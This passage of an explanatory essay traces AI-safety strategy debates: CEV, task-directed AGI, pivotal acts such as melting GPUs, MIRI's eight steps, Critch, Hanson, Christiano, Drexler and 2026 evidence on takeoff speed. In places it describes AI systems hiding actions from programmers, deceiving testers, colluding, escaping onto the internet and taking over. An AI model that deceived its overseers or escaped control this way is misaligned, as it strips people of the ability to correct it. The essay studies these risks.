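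- Being closer to the people they wish they were removes desires that people disown. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Helping Fred does not then include killing Steve.
- Growing up further together means that the AI predicts how people would develop in one another's company, because other people are part of what makes a person kinder.

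The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and settled a wish was as well as how many people shared it, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill everyone's life with them. Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky had doubts about building them into the starting design, because they could make a poor design too hard to replace. He still wanted a young AI to ask a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict.

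He chose something this elaborate because he thought any short list of principles would lose most of what people care about. He pictured human motivation, very roughly, as a sum:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Each term stands for one of the hundreds of drives in human psychology (245 is only an illustrative number). Programmers who gave an AI ten commandments would at best transfer rough copies of ten terms. The AI would then ignore the other 235 and might, for instance, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

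CEV avoids the list by having the AI read all the terms from people's minds. But a sovereign decides everything, so any value its procedure misses will be absent from the entire future. The plan therefore needs nearly complete value loading, even though nobody has to write the values down. Yudkowsky relaxed this requirement a little by letting the AI work out which procedure humanity would prefer and switch to that one. The programmers did not have to get the first version exactly right, but it had to be good enough to answer extremely complex questions about what people would want, because a version that misread people badly would also misread their views on its replacement.

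CEV also had a political purpose. Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted a design that referred moral questions back to humanity. If the design worked, nobody, including the people who built the AI, would personally hold its power.

### From a sovereign to a task

In the same essay, Yudkowsky warned that he might drop CEV within a year. He kept it as an ideal, but by the mid-2010s he thought a sovereign might be impossibly hard to build. Bostrom had contrasted sovereigns with genies, which carry out one command and then wait for the next. In 2015, Yudkowsky developed the genie idea as "task-directed AGI" on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment he had helped start. Eli Tyre, a writer who knew people at MIRI, later recalled a deliberate change of target around 2016, though he was not confident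 of the date.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines the term as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. If told to paint a car pink, it paints one car and stops, rather than covering the universe with pink cars to keep raising its score. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it needs only as much ability as the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Telling an AI what it means to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects is hard, but probably easier than telling it everything that matters. According to Arbital, building a task-directed AGI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

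Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, summed up the safety advantage as "don't run the search". For example, if an AI never looks for ways to influence its operators, nobody has to make sure it rejects the harmful ones. He also noted that limits are harder to set than they look. More ability is useful for almost any job, so designers would have to work in many places at once to remove the AI's reasons for acquiring it. An AI can also often use its more general skills to work out a skill its designers left out.

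Christiano argued with Yudkowsky about this in the comments on the Arbital page. He imagined a genie that usually predicts what its user would say and only occasionally asks. He thought its errors would mostly be harmless, because even a crude model of people could predict that they won't order their own deaths. He argued that a genie that waited for real instructions would fall far behind, since people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would find exactly those proposals that its users would approve by mistake. He thought a sovereign was more likely than not to be much harder to build than a cautious genie. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything specified at all, in which case a sovereign would be only 1% harder.

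How much the smaller target helps depends on which of these is true. Suppose a team has already solved the problems that both kinds of AI share. Let v be its chance of then succeeding with a sovereign and t its chance with a task-directed AGI. Let u be the chance that the people who control the task-directed AGI use it well and go on to reach a good future. The task is the better choice when:

t × u > v

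If t is 50% and v is 5% (both numbers are invented), the task is better as long as u is above 10%. If the sovereign is only slightly harder, so that v is 49.5%, u has to be above 99% for the task to be better.

u would probably be far lower than that, because a task-directed AGI tempts its users every time they give it an order, whereas a sovereign mainly tempts its makers while they are building it. CEV was supposed to settle who would hold the power, so Yudkowsky reopened that question when he dropped CEV as the goal of the first AI.

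Some later proposals are even less ambitious. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, described one in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Researchers had usually imagined an AI with a useful goal, such as curing cancer, that would also accept correction. Harms would make accepting correction its only goal. The AI would obey the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways and tell them when something might be going wrong. He considers even this high-risk, and proposes it in case developers insist on building superintelligence. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, describes how an AI of this kind could lead back to the original goal of building a sovereign. If people could correct each failed attempt, they might have a working one after 10,000 tries.

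### What counts as a pivotal act?

A task-directed AGI does whatever its users ask, so the strategy needed a task that was worth the risk of building the AGI. MIRI called such a task a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry calls this a guarded term, which means that people should not stretch its definition, because they will often have a motive to do so.

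Suppose a researcher gets a grant for AI safety and finds it easier to write about unemployed truck drivers than about controlling a superintelligence. He could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link may be real, but truck drivers' jobs are one small influence on growth among many, so his paper would hardly change the chance of a good future. The definition excludes arguments like this, in which an action adds a little to something large that has many other causes.

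In Arbital's main example of a pivotal act, a task-directed AGI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs simulations of them, called uploads, 10,000 times faster than normal. Each upload does about 27 years of work in a day. The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, but the act counts as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. Without the AI, the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at ordinary speed, with little time to check their work.

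The entry reuses Yudkowsky's deck of cards, in which a black ace is a fatal superintelligence and a red ace is a good one. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but would not change the nature of the game. The two cards differ in degree, and Arbital's entry acknowledges that nobody would need the category of pivotal actions if people could calculate how much each action helps.

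Making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today would count, as would preventing every hostile superintelligence. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis would not. A world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies is on the list of borderline cases. That is a little odd, because such a government might keep people from building AGI for as long as it lasted, and nobody would need an AGI to set it up.

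The word "pivotal" originally covered disasters too, so an AI turning the universe into paperclips counted as a pivotal event. This confused discussions of how hard pivotal acts are, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. By late 2021 researchers were using the term only for good events, and the entry now calls the bad ones existential catastrophes. Some people still stretched the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years, but a delay is pivotal only if somebody has a plan that can succeed in the time gained.

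### Strong enough and narrow enough

Arbital describes the search for a pivotal act as the central question for any limited AI. The act must change the world's situation, and an AI that does only that task must be much safer to build than one that does everything. Meeting only the second condition is easy. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe, and so is Google Maps, but neither can stop somebody from building a dangerous AI.

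Yudkowsky came to believe that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to keep every other project in the world from building AGI a year later. If people could do this without an AGI, he argued, they would not have to wait for one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley who had once worked at MIRI, quotes this argument from Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). On this view, the AI has to be powerful even if its task is narrow, so a narrow task helps only by reducing the number of things the AI must understand and get right.

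One proposal was the behaviorist genie, an AI that understands materials and machines very well but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. It could do advanced engineering but would be poorly equipped to manipulate its operators. It would also have trouble with any task that depends on knowing what people want, so its makers would have to find a pivotal act that was almost entirely physical.

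Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was melting all GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train most AI systems. He used it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take and how far outside normal politics it would be. He didn't propose it as a plan, because he thought it was unrealistic and that an AI able to do it safely would be harder to align than one built for the act he had in mind, which he did not name. When people objected to the example, he could reassure them that he didn't intend to do it. One critic asked whether this had ever reassured anybody, since he was also telling them that the real idea was similarly extreme.

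Wei Dai asked Yudkowsky what would happen after the chips had melted. Unless a major government or a coalition backed the team, Dai expected the nearest authority to arrest its members, seize the AGI and use it for something else. Rivals could then rebuild their hardware and continue. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a political problem and did not know how to solve it, but it looked far less impossible to him than alignment. He could more easily imagine the head of DeepMind making an emergency pact with Singapore than anyone aligning the AI. Dai doubted that a small country could protect the team from larger ones, especially after the team had destroyed so much of other people's property. He also worried that someone might unexpectedly solve alignment and the political problem would remain because nobody had been working on it.

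*We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, makes much the same criticism. It asks what would stop people from building new GPUs, and argues that the idea pays too much attention to hardware and too little to people and power. This is a serious problem for the example, because melting the chips once would only delay everyone. To end the danger, the team would have to keep watching for new chips and destroying them, which would be a permanent form of government instead of a single act.

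### The eight steps of 2017

MIRI (2017) fitted these ideas together in the "Strategic background" section of its December fundraising post. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked what was most likely to have brought that outcome about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do at the time. The steps therefore run backward from the distant future:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about.
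2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to gain the necessary knowledge and judgment. People might use this time to solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.
3. The stable period can begin only after the end of the acute risk period, the time during which some project could cause an existential catastrophe with AGI and nothing reliably prevents it.
4. Someone ends the acute risk period by using a technology that reduces the risk.
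5. Task-directed AGI systems help to develop that technology by automating a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
6. This requires a minimal aligned AGI, which has only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.
7. An operationally adequate project, as MIRI called one with enough security, resources and commitment to alignment, has a lead in AGI (7a). Its developers also understand how the system works while they are building it (7b).
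8. Leading researchers have deliberately steered toward kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

Sovereign AI is still on this list, but only as something people might build during the stable period. MIRI thought anyone who hurried to lock in a particular idea of the best future would make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out. This is a large change from 2004, when Yudkowsky hoped the first superintelligence could work out humanity's wishes itself. Under the new plan, people would have time to think before anyone made an irreversible decision.

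The fifth step is the most open to dispute. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period, but did not argue for this at length in the post. MIRI also looked only for a technology. If governments could end the danger through an agreement, nobody would need a minimal aligned AGI for that purpose, and the last four steps would no longer be necessary. In a footnote, MIRI said that there were other, less likely paths to a good outcome, and that the world should put some resources into them.

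To meet the requirement in 7b, developers would have to explain what all of the system's advanced computation was doing, much as a security engineer explains why a program has no unforeseen weaknesses. They would have to state and check every assumption behind the explanation, and change the system only in ways that kept it understandable. Step 8 follows from this requirement. MIRI expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after they were built would mean "long, multi-year delays" at best. By that estimate, aligning the wrong kind of AGI could easily use up the two-year lead that Yudkowsky wanted an adequate project to have.

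Some readers of the list took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", as if MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as possible before launching. MIRI added a note in which Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications, explained that "minimal" referred to capabilities. He said developers should make alignment their top priority and engineer the system to be far safer than seemed necessary. They should also give it no more ability than the task required, because each extra capability was one more thing to align. But they should not rely on weakness to keep the system safe, because it might turn out to be more capable than they expected.

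Others thought the eight steps were MIRI's own work plan, but Bensinger explained that they described how success would most plausibly come about, if it came at all. MIRI was working on step 8, by trying to understand which kinds of AI could be aligned and sharing what it learned with developers. It was not trying to build an AGI. The list starts by assuming success, so it gives no estimate of how likely success was. The post promised more detail, but Bensinger later said that MIRI had repeatedly failed to put its thoughts in a form it was comfortable publishing.

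### Critch's case against the intention

The list could make it seem natural for a careful company to plan to stop all the others. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argued that having this plan would do harm long before anyone had an AGI. He wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first team with a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, though perhaps without hurting anyone. He said many others joked about it without making their real views clear.

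A team with that intention would have to recruit people who could tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Critch expected other institutions to distrust such a team and refuse to work with it. As the team grew, its members would begin to distrust one another too, since new employees would have doubts and old ones would leave for competitors. Those who left would tell others that the company was willing to invade other people's property. Its rivals would then fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. If the team did build something powerful, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could shut it down or prepare a defense.

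This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams take fewer precautions the more they mind another team's success. A company has good reason to mind strongly if it expects the winner to destroy its hardware. So a plan to end the race can make it more dangerous while it lasts, and a team that has such a plan but fails to win will have increased the risk without ending the race.

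Critch also thought the reasoning behind the plan had a gap. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group built a safe AGI and the world let the other projects continue, one of them would probably build a fatal one eventually. But he denied that the first group therefore had to stop the others itself. A company working towards AGI would probably develop other surprising capabilities along the way, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those people could then help bring in regulation. Critch was even willing for humanity to develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet. He objected only to AGI developers being the ones who planned to do it.

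His second post, in June 2022, proposed looking for pivotal outcomes without relying on a single pivotal act. One example was what he called an AI immune system, which would combine much better computer security with a network of devices able to shut down hardware running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each put part of it in place. He accepted Yudkowsky's claim that weak pivotal acts do not exist, but took it as a reason not to want one institution to carry out a strong one. A process could go forward piece by piece. He did not predict that humanity would manage the necessary cooperation.

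### Can many actors do it instead?

Several people replied that Critch's alternative depended on institutions that nobody knew how to persuade. People who favored a pivotal act usually pictured a world in which they feared AGI and most organizations did not. Saying that the task belonged to the United Nations would do them little good if they had no way to make it care. One said that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that technical ability could substitute for political ability, and vice versa. A group that could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, while one with unlimited political power would need no AI, and any real plan would need some of both abilities. Critch liked this framing because it replaced an either-or choice with a question of degree.

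Yudkowsky objected that the immune system sounded less frightening than melting GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a blunt example to be honest about how frightening any such plan would be.

The discussion that followed partly supported him. An engineer with experience of secure hardware explained that people can build systems that are nearly impossible to hack if those systems accept only a few predefined kinds of message. A monitor for rogue AI cannot be so selective, because it has to examine whatever traffic an attacker sends. Another participant pointed out that a monitor that never changed would fall behind the newest AI, while each update would give an attacker another way in. The engineer thought such a system might simply fail to notice the AI. He also asked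 what it would do if the AI appeared to be in China or Russia, a question that spreading the work among many institutions does not answer.

Critch and his critics agreed that a safe project had to stop the others to end the risk. One reader disagreed, arguing that a leading project could instead use its AI to strengthen everyone's defenses, deter attacks and help people cooperate, and that its lead might grow as it did so. The reader later withdrew the comment. But under this proposal the other projects would keep developing more powerful systems, so the defenses would have to hold against all of them for as long as anyone kept building. How hard that would be depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend, which neither side had measured.

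Another reply was that a team's early intentions would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI, once built, could advise the team on whether to act alone or work with others, and could talk it out of a bad plan. This may be true of the final decision, but it doesn't address Critch's concern about the years before, when rivals would be reacting to the team's intentions and there would be no AGI to consult.

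Bensinger was happy for people to study pivotal processes but did not want them to treat pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10% chance that humanity would need a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it carefully in advance. He also distinguished between a project that is unlikely to cause a disaster and one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the chance that a bad test would hurt someone, but he thought the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, extra partners and procedures might keep a careful AGI project from doing damage but also make it too slow to prevent damage by others.

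Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought the concept of a pivotal act drew people's attention to single dramatic actions and away from options such as a program with an 80% chance of getting 20% more AI developers to take safety seriously, or a collection of small changes that together shifted the balance. Bensinger thought that if the future was saved, there was a 2% to 5% chance that a distributed process would have saved it. Kulveit gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds. Kulveit thought he and Bensinger disagreed largely because he expected change to be more continuous. Bensinger expected AGI to be a new kind of invention that would become extremely dangerous soon after it first worked, leaving no time for small changes to add up.

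## What happens to the strategy if takeoff is gradual or shared by many developers?

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky partly allowed for the gradual change that Kulveit expected. He wrote that if no sharp jump came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly. He didn't say who would do that work or how long people should wait before concluding that no jump was coming.

Slower or more widely shared progress would weaken the first three premises of the classical argument, which concern how fast an AI improves, whether rivals keep up and what the leader can do. It would not affect the other three, because an AI that improves slowly can still have bad goals, seek resources and lack some essential part of human values. Somebody would still have to solve alignment, but many developers would have to use the solution, and they may have time to learn from mistakes that don't kill anyone.

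Whether a takeoff is gradual and whether it is shared are separate questions. One company could spend ten years on a takeoff in secret, or thousands of firms could go through one in a few months by buying one another's tools. Robin Hanson expected fast growth that many owners would share. He guessed that an economy run by brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, would double somewhere between once a week and once a month.

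### Hanson's case for trade and law

In a November 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson agreed that if Yudkowsky was right about takeoff, and nobody could stop everyone else from trying to build a superintelligence, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with a friendly one. But he found it hard to believe that an AI would go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, because that is much shorter than one team's usual lead over another or the time a rival needs to react.

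Hanson offered the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better tools, and he then led a team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without ever gaining a dominant position. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had not helped enough in making better tools.

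Hanson then listed more than a dozen factors that affect how large a lead the winner of a technology race has. The lead shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards or need one another's products, when they own shares in one another, and when antitrust law keeps anyone from winning too much. He advised people who feared a single dominant AI to strengthen these factors. MIRI later gave almost the opposite advice, since an operationally adequate project has to keep its discoveries from leaking.

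Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added several of his own. He doubted that they would be strong enough, and described three situations:

- Progress is smooth, and nobody can take everything even if developers share nothing.
- Progress is somewhat steep. If developers keep their discoveries to themselves, one of them pulls ahead by compound growth and dominates the rest. If they share, the leader stays a small part of the whole.
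- Progress contains cliffs. Even after years of sharing, one more discovery lets a single developer take over the world.

He put nanotechnology in the middle situation and AI in the last one. This matters for strategy because people's choices decide the outcome in the middle situation. If a careful team keeps its work secret to protect its lead, and this drives its rivals to do the same, the team could cause the contest it hoped to win. In the last situation, sharing would not have saved anybody, so secrecy does less harm.

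Hanson also worried about how people would react to a plan to take over the world. He argued that a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does, and that people can frame any big technology as a total war. In his view, an AI project that said its AI would take over the world had more or less declared war on the world, even if the AI was going to be kind. If takeover turned out to be hard, the announcement would only have provoked a serious conflict. Yudkowsky objected that he had yet to stab anyone in the throat and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket. Critch later argued against pivotal act intentions on very similar grounds to Hanson's. The danger Hanson and Critch describe is greatest in a gradual takeoff, because rivals who feel threatened would have years to respond rather than a few days.

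Hanson suggested keeping conflicts small by having AI projects cooperate, share information and buy shares in one another. He took the idea partly from Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers instead of nations. A banker whose country faces an attack can fight or buy control of the attacker. A project that owns a fifth of its rival loses less when the rival wins, which lowers the enmity in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

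Cross-ownership makes the winner treat other people better, but it doesn't make the winner's AI safe. Hanson treated safety as a separate problem, and thought failures would come mainly from developers who wrongly believed they controlled their AIs. If every project understood the danger, he expected them to isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down enough to follow what was happening. He proposed spreading good information about the risk, for example through prediction markets, and saw some grounds for regulation, since a developer would not bear all the harm from a very destructive AI. Yudkowsky replied that developers who understood the danger would still not know what to do about it. He thought they needed new mathematics, and that without it "all good guys are helpless". The premises that survive a gradual or shared takeoff still matter here, because law and good information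 can get developers to use a safe method only once somebody has found one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the law would protect people. As he understood Hanson, AIs with all sorts of motives would come to do most of the world's work, and they would respect human property because they relied on the same legal system to protect them from each other. That is roughly how rich old people stay safe among stronger young ones. But it works only while the people who enforce the law benefit from it, and AIs that could coordinate well might write a new legal system that protected only themselves.

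Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought AIs of different designs would store their concepts in incompatible forms, so most new systems would have to relearn everything from standard examples. Hanson said it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, and thought an AI would have to inherit large parts of what people already know. Each was partly right. Language models do learn from raw text with a fairly simple architecture, and each developer trains its own, but the text contains an enormous amount of human knowledge, and nearly every developer has access to much of it. That makes it easier for followers to keep up than Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

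Hanson later also argued from a gradual takeoff that it was better to wait. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, in September 2019 he thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and money spent in 2019 would no longer be available then. This argument works only if people gain that understanding well before the danger arrives. A researcher who waited from 2019 to 2026 would have had far better systems to study, but would have lost seven years of a period that may be fairly short.

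### Christiano's case for methods that everyone can afford

Paul Christiano gave the most exact definition of gradual takeoff in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy today. Christiano expected somewhat weaker AI to have already changed the world a great deal before AI could double output in a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the gradualist side from Hanson but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

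Even Christiano's slow takeoff is quick by ordinary standards. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's alignment research podcast, he guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might say one month. Christiano reasoned that the cost of getting a given result from AI halves roughly every year. This matters little while AI does a small part of the work, but once AIs replace researchers and other workers, running twice as many for the same money is more like having twice as many people.

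Those few years would change what a team has to do. If many developers reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, even a brilliant alignment method has limited value if only one of them can use it. Developers who adopt the method must not fall behind those who don't. It also has to work on the kind of machine learning developers already use, since they won't all switch to a design derived from a theory of agents. The extra years would also let researchers test methods on AIs that are too weak to do irreparable harm, and use those AIs to find better methods.

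Suppose ten developers each use an alignment method with a 10% chance of failing (these numbers are invented). What the developers should do depends on how many failures the world can survive.

| | Ten independent methods | The same method for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer fails | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that most of them fail | About 1 in 7,000 | 10% |

Every developer should use the best available alignment method if a single hostile AI can destroy humanity. But if a Friendly majority can hold off the rest, a mixture of methods is far safer, because a hidden mistake in one method wouldn't corrupt every AI. A method that every developer could easily adopt would therefore remove the danger that some use a worse one, but add the danger that all of them share a hidden mistake. In practice, developers' methods are neither identical nor fully independent, since developers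 read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

Christiano did not expect a gradual takeoff to be safe. He told Filan to imagine ten bad employees for every human being. If people delegate almost all work, including running armies, to AIs with different goals, they may have no other way to get things done and no means of taking the power back. He usually pictured failure without a single day of conquest. He compared humanity to a very rich man who gives his subordinates instructions that are never carried out, and who cannot work out whom to hold responsible.

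This picture makes the majoritarian strategy more demanding than it was in Yudkowsky's table. Besides stopping the occasional hostile AI, the Friendly majority has to stay Friendly while people understand less and less of what it does.

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) with a list of agreements and disagreements. He put the risk of losing control of the future through misaligned AI at about 20%, but he thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could lower the risk in smaller ways, by helping with alignment research, showing people convincing evidence of the danger and using up the "free energy" that a hostile AI might use. For example, if ordinary AIs have already repaired the world's insecure software, a hostile one cannot exploit its flaws to seize computers.

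A reader pointed out that people might not let their AIs do this. Few governments would let an aligned AI take charge of their country's nuclear weapons. People might also reasonably refuse to have friendly microscopic machines released across the whole planet, even if that were the best defense against hostile ones. A hostile AI would act without permission in both cases. This seriously limits defense by a Friendly majority, because the restraint that makes those AIs Friendly can also leave them weaker than we would expect from their numbers.

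People may also be unable to tell whether the help they get from weaker AIs is good. Christiano argued that in almost every field it is much easier to check a piece of research than to produce it. Software engineers among his readers disagreed, since they find it much easier to write a program that seems to work than to prove that it does. Another reader mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map, which contained an honest mistake that mathematicians missed for eleven years. Christiano hoped to get around this problem by training AIs on small tasks with quick feedback and then combining them on large projects, so that people would only have to check the pieces. That works well for a formal proof, where each step can be checked on its own, but a long informal argument can be wrong even if each page looks fine.

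Yudkowsky replied to the gradualists that an AI's behavior can change suddenly at the last step, even if its abilities grow gradually. In 2021 he accepted that before an AI could hide all its actions from its programmers, an earlier one would be able to hide 95% of them. But the earlier AI would avoid doing anything suspicious because it would probably get caught. Its programmers would see good behavior and learn nothing about what an AI does once it is sure of success. If he was right, a gradual takeoff would give researchers plenty of practice, but none with the most important failure, which happens only when an AI is sure it will succeed.

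### Drexler's services

Hanson and Christiano both changed the number of AIs in the argument. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned what kind of thing a superintelligence would be. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that people had usually imagined it as a mind that pursues its own goals, a picture borrowed from an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking instead about comprehensive AI services. A service performs a kind of task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. Together, enough services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any one of them having a plan for the world.

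Services can also improve quickly. Developers can automate the work of developing new AI, so Drexler expected AI to speed up its own progress. But this would happen across an industry of separate tools, with people choosing what to build next, rather than inside one system that rewrites itself. On this view, there might never be a "first superintelligence" for a careful team to build. Safety work would involve keeping each service to a limited task, checking what it produces and using some services to check others. Drexler thought developers could make it hard for these services to collude by building them in different ways, limiting their contact and giving them opposing jobs.

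Drexler's proposal for separate AI services resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, and demand for finished work gives developers a reason to connect the services until they amount to an agent. By late 2026, developers ran their models both as single agents and in large teams. The proposal is still useful as advice, because a company can choose not to give a coding system access to the company's bank account, but it is less reliable as a forecast. It also doesn't settle who would hold power, since one company or government could own most of the services and gain a decisive advantage even if the systems had no goals of their own.

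### The evidence to late 2026

Most of the public evidence favors gradual progress. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks the time horizon of AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. This growth is very fast, but it shows no sudden jump, such as from one hour to a thousand over a weekend.

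In 2026 a writer on LessWrong revisited Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply, and concluded that Christiano's views had held up much better over the four years since. Christiano had expected developers to train AIs on many short tasks, and people to use them as close collaborators, well before any AI could transform science alone. Both had happened by 2026, but the sudden gain in ability that Yudkowsky warned of had not, even though AI companies already relied heavily on AI in their own research. The writer thought this changed the problem, because developers only had to handle the small step from each model to the next and didn't need the methods that aligned GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4.

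Other readers doubted that small steps in ability mean small steps in danger. One granted that capabilities might not jump at all, but compared the risk to a line that stays flat for a long time and then turns upward. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at 0 on some scale, and developers start at -50 and advance one point a month. Until they reach 0, every release looks harmless and every safety test seems to work. Then a step no bigger than the others produces the first system that can deceive its testers without being caught. Steady progress is therefore good evidence about the next model's abilities but weaker evidence about its safety. This also makes Yudkowsky's fallback hard to act on, since years of harmless releases don't rule out a later jump.

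Another reader said there had been no intelligence explosion so far because people were still the bottleneck. AIs could not yet judge their own ideas over long periods, so they needed researchers to keep them from getting stuck. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, which gradually removes that bottleneck. A steady trend is also weak evidence about designs that nobody uses yet. If a new kind of AI starts out worse than the current kind but improves faster, overall progress looks smooth until the new kind overtakes the current one, then suddenly speeds up.

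Christiano seems to have become less confident in a slow takeoff, though the evidence is second-hand. Around the end of 2021, he gave it two chances in three. A commenter on the 2026 post wrote that he had spoken to Christiano a few days earlier, and that Christiano now thought a slow takeoff, by his own definition, was only 40% likely. The same commenter noted that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI did well sooner than Christiano expected.

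The 40% does not mean that Christiano now expects one AI to take over in a week, because his definition is based on the growth of the world economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains how steady technical progress can fail to meet that definition. While the part of the economy that AI drives is small, its growth hardly shows in the total.

Suppose that AI makes up 1% of the economy and the rest grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, total output more than doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part grows tenfold every year, total output rises by only about 26% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate. The rest of the economy has less time to respond when AI improves faster, so people who now expect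 powerful AI sooner than they used to also tend to expect a fast takeoff by this measure.

World output is also a poor warning signal. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, partly because regulation and habit keep new technology from changing the economy quickly. He pointed out that designing a vaccine already took only a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. Both he and a recent convert to fast takeoff would therefore predict the ordinary growth seen in 2026.

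The gap between developers matters more to the build-first strategy than economic growth does, and the gap between public models is small. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models at or near the frontier. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, came from China and were some months behind. This is much closer to Hanson's crowded market than to a single project far ahead of everyone else. Open-weight models also limit any plan that depends on controlling a few companies, because a developer can't withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied.

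But public models may give a misleading picture of the race. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies held models far more powerful than the ones they sold. If each has kept back about as much as the other, the gap between them is the same as their public models suggest, but both are further ahead of everyone who has to release models to earn money or attract users. If one has kept back much more, outsiders would not know. Published test scores had made the race look like the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows the others' capabilities, but private models move it back toward the case where each team knows only its own.

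Whether weaker AIs will help with alignment in time is also uncertain. Oliver Habryka argued in the 2026 discussion that AIs were improving fastest at software and AI research, where a computer can check the answer, and remained poor at the conceptual work that alignment needs. If so, automation would shorten the time left for alignment work more than it would speed up that work. Another participant replied that the best published results from automated research were about safety rather than capabilities, partly because safety experiments need less computing power, but he conceded that these were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The evidence so far supports Christiano more on how AI develops than on whether its development will make alignment easy enough.

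### What a lead is worth now

METR's figures make it possible to say roughly what a lead in calendar time means. If the time horizon doubles every d months, a developer that is L months ahead has a horizon longer by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

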